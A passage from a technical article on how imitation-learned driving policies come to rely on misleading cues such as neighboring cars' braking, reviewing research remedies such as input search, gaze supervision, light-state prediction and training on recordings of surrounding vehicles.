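| Green light, nobody present | 0% | 10% | 10% |

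In the example, in 98% of ordinary traffic, neighboring cars brake at a red light or drive on at a green one. These scenes test whether a policy can drive among other cars, but all three policies do well in them.

The red light on an empty road reveals dependence, and the green light on an empty road is its control. A policy that stopped on every empty road, like the overcautious novice in Goal Cycle, would do perfectly at the red light without having recognized it. The useful figure is therefore a difference:

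response to the light when alone = P(stop | red, nobody) − P(stop | green, nobody)

It is zero for the policy that follows its neighbors and 80 percentage points for the other two.

A policy that uses the report only when alone passes the solo test but fails when its neighbors drive through a red light. It conforms to its neighbors but does not depend on them. If the neighbors brake a second or two late, the same scene tests the first mover. Having the neighbors brake at a green light tests whether their braking is enough to stop the policy. Stopping there can be sensible because the neighbors may have seen a pedestrian. Engineers should therefore record how often it happens without counting it as an error.

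A few runs per scene are not enough to detect rare failures. Even if a policy stops at all of 300 red lights on empty roads, we can be only about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such lights.

The car's own motion also has to be the same in every scene. Students at Carnegie Mellon University inserted pedestrians into the camera images of recorded drives and checked whether a planner called RAP would stop for them. At 3 m/s, it planned a correct stop in 49% of 144 scenes. When they changed the acceleration in its input to show the car already braking at 2 m/s², it did so in 97%. They concluded that RAP can plan a stop but doesn't brake hard enough from the image alone. However, a car that keeps braking at 2 m/s² from 3 m/s stops within 1.5 seconds, so a planner that only continued the car's current motion would also do well.

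### Why recordings cannot settle the question

Watching a policy in its usual surroundings can't reveal which cue it uses if the cues always occur together. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) demonstrated this with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor was grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where each floor type always went with the same pill location, while Agent B trained with all four combinations.

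In mazes where the floor and the pill matched, both agents reached the pill in about 99% of runs. The researchers then changed the pill's position independently of the floor. Agent B still went to the pill in 99.6% of runs, but agent A did so only about half the time. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's choice followed the floor in about 99% of runs, while agent B's followed it about half the time.

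To calculate the effect of moving the pill, they averaged over the floor types as often as each occurs overall, not as often as it occurs with the pill on that side:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

T is the arm the agent chooses, R is the pill's position, and F is the floor. The sum includes a combination of floor and pill position that never occurs in agent A's usual mazes, so an analyst has to create it.

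Tests in traffic require one more step because turning a light red also makes the neighboring drivers brake, whereas moving the pill left the floor unchanged. In the worked example, a policy that follows its neighbors would stop in 98% of the scenes in which an engineer switched the light to red. The engineer therefore has to control the neighbors as well as the light, which in practice means using a simulator or a closed track.

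Asking a driving model to explain itself does not replace testing how it drives. Some recent models both answer questions about a scene and plan a path through it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites results from the CausalDriveBench benchmark in which the accuracy of models' answers about causes was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths.

Experiments of this kind also don't show whether a policy fails alone because it doesn't detect the hazard or because it detects the hazard but doesn't act on it. The Carnegie Mellon students found that inserting stop signs into the images barely changed RAP's planned path. The signs did visibly change activity in the part of the network that processes images, so the planning part was failing to use information available to it.

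### Asking the expert or trying policies out

An engineer who finds that a policy uses the wrong cue can look for a policy that uses better ones. De Haan and colleagues do this by training one network that can work with any selection of its inputs:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep. Multiplying each input by its entry in G sets the others to zero. During training, G changes at random, so the network learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections of n inputs.

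They then search for the best selection in one of two ways. They can do trial runs with different selections, record the total reward of each run, and estimate how much each input helps. Or they can collect the situations in which the chosen action varies most between selections, and ask the expert what to do in them.

On MountainCar and Hopper, where the false cue was the expert's previous action, both methods identified the true causes. Trial runs needed only tens of episodes. The comparison method, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert how it would have acted in the situations the learner reached, and retrains on the answers. It needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Trial runs also worked on the three Atari games, but expert queries didn't, probably because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict reward.

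The search needs inputs that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs mathematically, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For the games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate numbers, which lowered the reward somewhat.

The roads chosen for the cloned car's trial runs would determine the result. In the crowded city, a policy that follows the neighbors is right in 98% of scenes and one that uses only the report is right in 90%, so the search would choose the first policy. If the reward counts every mistake equally, the second policy scores higher only when more than 44% of the trial scenes are on empty roads. If missing a red light counts as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, it scores higher once about 9% of the scenes are on empty roads.

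DAgger has a similar limit, since the expert can correct the learner only in situations the learner encounters. The cloned car rarely needs correcting on busy streets. Each red light it runs on an empty street would produce a useful correction, but someone has to supervise those drives and prevent accidents.

Retraining on corrections can also improve a policy slowly. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a robot arm had to insert three types of plug into sockets, with ten trials for each type. Retraining the policy on two hours of human corrections raised its success rate from 10% to 20%. With the same amount of human work, adding a separate network to correct the policy raised it to 53%. The test involved no other agents, and the task required precision more than a new cue.

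A policy can also learn from trial runs throughout its training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes one such system, RAD, which uses reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, with rewards meant to teach it causal relationships in traffic. The teacher policy in *DriveZero* showed that such rewards have to penalize running a red light even when no other car is near.

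### Changing how demonstrations start

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find false cues without expert queries or rewards. They start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state, so that nothing earlier can have linked the different parts of the state. They then check each input for two statistical links:

- Some part of the starting state must be linked to the input.
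- The same part must be linked to what the expert does in the next few steps.

If no part of the state has both links, the method hides the input from the policy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. One assumption is that the expert isn't misled by irrelevant information.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. The images included a colored square or a dot that showed the expert's previous action. The method clearly outperformed ordinary cloning on both tasks. It performed almost as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the mark by hand, though a gap remained on the reaching task, probably because the compressed inputs still mixed the mark with other features.

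Whether this method would hide the neighbors from the cloned car depends on what the engineers randomize. If they randomize only the light and let the neighbors react, the light affects both the neighbors' braking and the expert's, so the method keeps the neighbors as an input. If they also randomize the neighbors' braking independently of the light, and the expert ignores it, the method hides the neighbors. Either way, a human driver would have to drive through many staged scenes, and if that driver brakes for the car in front, the method would rightly keep that car as an input.

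### Hiding inputs during training

Permanently hiding an input also removes any useful information it carries, so a policy that can't observe its neighbors is less accurate in traffic. Hiding the input only some of the time during training can avoid this loss of accuracy.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used this idea in *ChauffeurNet*, a Waymo driving network trained on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. The network receives the car's own past positions, so it could learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions show that the car is already slowing. It would then never begin to slow by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore removed the past positions from half of the training examples and left only the current one, so that the network had to use other evidence in the scene to predict what the driver did next.

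De Haan and colleagues compared their search with this kind of dropout. Dropout helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than the search did, and it improved results on only one of the three Atari games. This may be because a network can learn one response for when the cue is present and another for when it is missing. The agent's own past is always available when the policy is running, so the network can keep using the response that copies it.

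The engineers want the policy to respond one way when neighboring cars are present and another way when it is alone. Suppose they hide the neighbors in a random half of the recordings and set the "nobody present" input in those. Because the choice of recordings doesn't depend on the light, these scenes have the same effect as recordings of empty roads. The policy learns to stop for a red report when it sees no cars, and it can still follow its neighbors in traffic. Without the extra input, it would also stop for red reports while its neighbors drove on, and nearly all of those stops would be unnecessary.

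Hiding cars in recorded drives assumes that the driver responded to the light and not to one of the hidden cars. Cases where this is false may explain why Roelofs and colleagues' predictor became less accurate when they deleted moving road users. Hiding cars also doesn't solve the first-mover problem, because the policy still treats visible cars that are driving on as a sign that the light is green.

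With camera images, engineers first have to decide which pixels to hide. OREO, a method from 2021, trains a network to describe each image with a limited set of visual codes, then picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them. Parts that share a code often belong to one type of object, so the policy can't rely on any single type. *GABRIL* reports OREO's scores on 15 Atari games, each averaged over eight trained networks. They were on average 13.0% higher than those of ordinary cloning on the normal games and 11.3% higher when the screen also displayed the previous action. The results varied widely by game. With the action displayed, OREO scored 492 on *DemonAttack*, compared with 263 for ordinary cloning, but 831 on *Alien*, compared with 1,002.

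In a driving version, OREO might sometimes hide all the cars and sometimes all the traffic lights. Hiding the lights would encourage the policy to rely on the cars, so OREO doesn't by itself favor the hazard over the social cue. It is also slow to train, so *GABRIL* left it out of its driving experiment.

### Using a driver's gaze

Where a human expert looks can indicate what matters in a scene. *GABRIL* records the expert's eye movements and adds a second penalty to the cloning objective:

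L = L_BC + λ · L_GP

L_BC is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong action. L_GP measures how much the network's pattern of activity across the image differs from a map of where the expert looked, and λ sets its weight. The map also includes where the expert looked shortly before and after each frame, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

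On the games with the previous action displayed, *GABRIL* scored 27.1% higher than ordinary cloning on average, more than twice OREO's advantage. Combining *GABRIL* with OREO raised the gain to 29.3%. In the CARLA driving simulator, *GABRIL* improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting. The driving data came from 71 minutes of driving, recorded with an eye tracker below the monitor. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces eye tracking with a vision-language model that marks the important parts of each image. In its CARLA tests, the misleading cue was again the car's previous action, shown as a red circle for braking and arrows for steering and throttle.

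The theory behind *GABRIL* assumes that irrelevant features don't affect where the expert looks. This is plausible for the games, where players have little reason to look at a displayed number. But drivers stopping for a light also watch the cars around them. A gaze map would mark both the light and the cars, so a policy could match the map well while deciding to stop based only on the cars.

An earlier method used gaze to decide which parts of the network to switch off at random during training. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) tested it on simulated tracks with and without other cars. The method increased the average distance driven before a mistake by 55%. But on the tracks without cars, the policy only had to follow the road, so the test couldn't show whether it had learned to recognize a hazard without other cars' behavior as a cue.

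### Training the network to represent the light

Engineers can also train the network to predict the state of the light. Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, added three slots to a driving model that combines images, route information and a small language model. The model uses these slots to predict whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. The correct answers came from the car's existing vision software, so nobody had to label them by hand. The researchers also gave extra weight to recordings of braking and setting off, because hard braking appears in only about 1.5% of frames.

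| Measure | Original model | Predicts the light | Predicts the light, with extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to cross the stop line on red | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Plans to stop on green | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

The full method avoids about five crossings per 1,000 red-light scenes and adds about seven false stops per 1,000 green-light scenes. These figures have no error estimates, so the difference on red lights could partly be chance. They also come from comparing planned paths with recordings, and the model never controlled a car. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues did not report separate results for scenes with and without other cars, so we can't tell whether the model became less reliant on them.

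The model's answer about the light's color agreed with the vision software 93.7% of the time, but this doesn't show that the planned path depends on the answer. RAP's response to stop signs shows that a network can encode a hazard without acting on it.

The worked example also suggests a limit to improving how the policy represents the light. When the software reports red and the neighbors drive on, the best prediction is that the expert will drive on too, unless the software is right more than 99.5% of the time. Below that accuracy, a better representation improves the policy's estimates but doesn't change its actions, so a policy that can't distinguish empty roads from moving traffic would still drive through the red light. A better representation would help more if combined with recordings that show what to do when no neighbor is braking.

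### Recordings of the surrounding cars

A recording car's sensors also capture the paths of the cars around it. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) used these paths as additional demonstrations. They redrew the scene from another car's position and trained the planner to do what that car did. They used data from nuPlan and tested the planner on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, scored out of 100.

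| Recorded scenarios | Original data | With one surrounding car added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.60 | 60.31 |
| 10,000 | 61.95 | 72.17 |
| 100,000 | 74.81 | 77.38 |

Adding two cars per scenario raised the score on the smallest dataset to 65.73, higher than the original planner scored with ten times as many scenarios. In the tests, the other cars repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the planner.

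This method could supply examples of first movers. Somewhere in the recordings, a car brakes for a red light before any of its neighbors do, even if the recording car was never the first. But Sonmez and colleagues chose cars by how much they turned, not by who reacted first. They add up each car's changes of heading, h, and choose car i with this probability:

P(i) = exp(hᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ/τ)

A lower τ favors turning cars more strongly. With τ = 0.5 and headings in radians, a car that turns through 90 degrees is about 23 times as likely to be chosen as one that brakes in a straight line. A first mover at a red light usually brakes in a straight line, so the rule selects such examples less often than random choice would.

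Engineers could instead select examples of cars that braked before any other car in view, but nuPlan would be a poor source because its traffic-light labels lag slightly behind the lights. The first car to brake would appear to do so while the label still showed green, so the planner's input would contain no reason for the braking. The recordings would need an independent record of the light, such as the camera image or a signal from the light itself.

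Many such examples may be needed. In the worked example, they would have to make up about 8% of all training scenes before stopping became the best response to a red report beside moving neighbors. The policy would then also stop more often when the report was wrong, unless it could tell from recent frames that the light had only just changed.

### Which remedies researchers have tested on other agents

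Most remedies for cloned policies have been tested against cues from the agent's own past, which engineers can easily add to or remove from the input. The table also includes remedies from the earlier experiments with several agents.

| Remedy | Misleading cue in the tests | Did the tests remove other agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Search over inputs (de Haan and colleagues) | Own previous action | No |
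| Random starting states (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Own previous action | No |
| Dropout of past positions (Bansal and colleagues) | Own past motion | No |
| OREO and *GABRIL* | Own previous action, in the altered games | No |
| Predicting the light (Sai Sudhakar and colleagues) | None isolated | No |
| Imitating surrounding cars (Sonmez and colleagues) | None isolated | No |
| Deleting road users in training (Roelofs and colleagues) | Irrelevant road users | Yes |
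| Control dropout (Schofield and colleagues) | Cars that always fit the simulator's plans | No |
| Solo episodes (Ndousse and colleagues) | Skilled agents | Yes |
| Expert dropout (Bhoopchand and colleagues) | An expert's route | Yes |

Solo episodes and expert dropout therefore have the strongest evidence of reducing dependence itself. However, the agents in those experiments used reinforcement learning, and the result for solo episodes comes from a single training run.

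Neither result applies when neighbors are present but wrong. The agent trained with expert dropout still followed the "anti-expert." Similarly, a car trained partly on empty roads could stop correctly at a red light when alone but still follow its neighbors through one.
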